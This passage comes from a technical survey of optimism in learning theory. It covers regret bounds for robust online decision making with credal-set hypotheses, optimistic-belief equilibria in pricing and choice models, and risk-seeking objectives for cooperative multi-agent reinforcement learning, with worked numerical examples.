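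IUCB also has a logarithmic bound, of order (nm)^(17/3) · log T / g, where g is a gap defined over the whole list of candidate matrices. If acting on a matrix P′ when the truth is P could lower the learner's guarantee, then P and P′ must differ in every column by a minimum amount, averaged over the rows the learner plays. The gap is zero if the list contains all matrices, so the bound applies only when the learner already knows a lot about the game.

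The condition may be stronger than necessary. In a column where P and P′ agree on the rows in use, the learner earns at least the value of P′. That value is no lower than the value of P, so the learner has no regret there.

### When several hypotheses are true

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, drop the linear structure and point out that the same behaviour can satisfy several credal-set hypotheses. A learner with low regret on all of them must earn about as much as the most valuable one guarantees. In rock-paper-scissors, one hypothesis could allow every opponent, for a value of 0, and another only opponents who never play rock, for a value of 1/3. A learner with low regret on both would earn about 1/3 a round against an opponent who never plays rock, and about 0 or more if that opponent later starts playing it.

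In each round of the algorithm, an estimator predicts the outcomes of every action, and the learner looks for a mixture of actions that would do well under all hypotheses close to the prediction, rather than picking the best hypothesis. Hypotheses further away get less weight, because playing the mixture would produce evidence against them. The distance is one-sided, so a hypothesis that allows the predicted outcomes counts as close even if it also allows many others.

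The regret is at most

2T · d + α + 2Tδ,

where δ is the chance of a bad estimate and d is the largest shortfall left after this weighting, which Appel and Kosoy call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. The term α limits how much the estimator overstates the rewards in total. It needs separate attention because a prediction can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too high. If a machine pays at least 0.7 under the hypothesis, always pays 0.8 in fact, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9, nothing contradicts the hypothesis, but the learner expects too much.

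The estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money when the market's predictions stray from what that hypothesis allows, and one extra bettor makes money when the market overstates rewards. The estimator sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can hold more than that total, so neither kind of error can continue for long. For 10,000 rounds, δ = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total overstatement is at most about 470.

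Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to games with H steps and S states, in which nature picks the reward and the next state from a permitted set after the learner acts. If the rewards in an episode add up to at most about 1, regret over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), where A is the number of the learner's actions. The earlier bound for this problem grows like T^(2/3). With ten states and four actions, the new bound is smaller only after about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

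The learner doesn't need to see nature's choices, but the algorithm isn't computationally efficient. It isn't known whether an efficient algorithm can match its √T rate.

### Optimistic beliefs that no data can correct

Some researchers use best-case choice to describe how players behave and don't claim that it helps them learn. Gui and Taşkesen (2026), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, start with a retailer who posts one price per period and sees only the profit at that price, which includes a random shock. Over time the retailer can learn how large the shocks are at every price, but not whether shocks at different prices move together, because it never sees the profits at two prices in the same period.

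Suppose two prices have the same average profit, and each has a shock of 1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two shocks then averages 0 if the shocks are always equal, 0.5 if they are independent and 1 if they are always opposite. An optimistic retailer assumes that they are opposite, so that one price always has a shock of 1. This assumption doesn't change the average profit of either price.

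Gui and Taşkesen define an equilibrium in which each player adopts the joint distribution of shocks that makes its best action worth the most, and plays each action with the probability that it is best under this belief. They prove that this equilibrium exists under mild conditions. If the players know the distribution of each individual shock, and these distributions are continuous, it is also a Nash equilibrium of a modified game that rewards players for spreading their choices across actions.

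The distribution of the shocks determines how players mix. Exponential shocks lead to the logit rule, a standard model of noisy choice in which probabilities grow exponentially with payoffs. With uniform shocks, poor actions can get probability zero. The two rules differ when an option has copies. Suppose a train is worth 1 and each of several identical buses is worth 0.9:

| Number of buses | Chance of taking the train, logit | Chance of taking the train, uniform shocks |
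|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 55% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% |

The second column of probabilities looks more sensible, but the comparison comes from calculations and simulated games, so it is not evidence about how people choose. Gui and Taşkesen show that data could refute the model if the distribution of each shock is fixed in advance. If beliefs are unrestricted, the model can fit any behaviour in which players use all their actions.

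The retailer's optimism is unrelated to exploration. Gui and Taşkesen prove that two joint distributions produce identical data under every policy if each individual shock has the same distribution in both, however long the player experiments. The retailer's optimism therefore never fades, whereas a UCB learner's fades as its confidence intervals narrow.

### Optimism about teammates as a taste for risk

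Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study teams with a shared reward, like the two teammates who choose whether to lift or wait. Zhang and colleagues score an action by

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · reward)],

where the average E is over the teammates' current behaviour and β is a positive number. A gambler with a taste for risk would rank bets in this way, because the exponential gives good outcomes extra weight.

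The two teammates earn 10 if both lift, 5 if both wait and −30 if only one lifts. If the partner lifts 40% of the time, lifting averages −14 and waiting averages −9, so an averaging learner waits. With β = 0.1, lifting scores 1.1 and waiting scores 0.1, so the learner lifts. The scores approach the best result of each action, 10 and 5, as β grows, and return to the averages as β shrinks to zero.

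Zhang and colleagues prove that the score equals the highest reward the team could get by changing its behaviour, minus a penalty for the size of the change. They extend this result to games with many steps and derive a rule for gradually improving the players' strategies. They report that in cooperative test problems, learners using this approach coordinated more reliably than both averaging learners and earlier optimistic methods.

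K-learning uses almost the same formula, but it averages over payoffs that the learner doesn't know yet, so its bonus disappears as data arrive. Here the bonus remains even if every payoff is known, and disappears only when the teammates stop varying their actions.

Players are meant to be optimistic about their teammates but not about luck, so the full theory takes an ordinary average over random state changes. The version in which each player learns from its own samples requires the players' actions to determine the next state. Otherwise, a player that averaged the exponentials of its own results would also give extra weight to lucky transitions.
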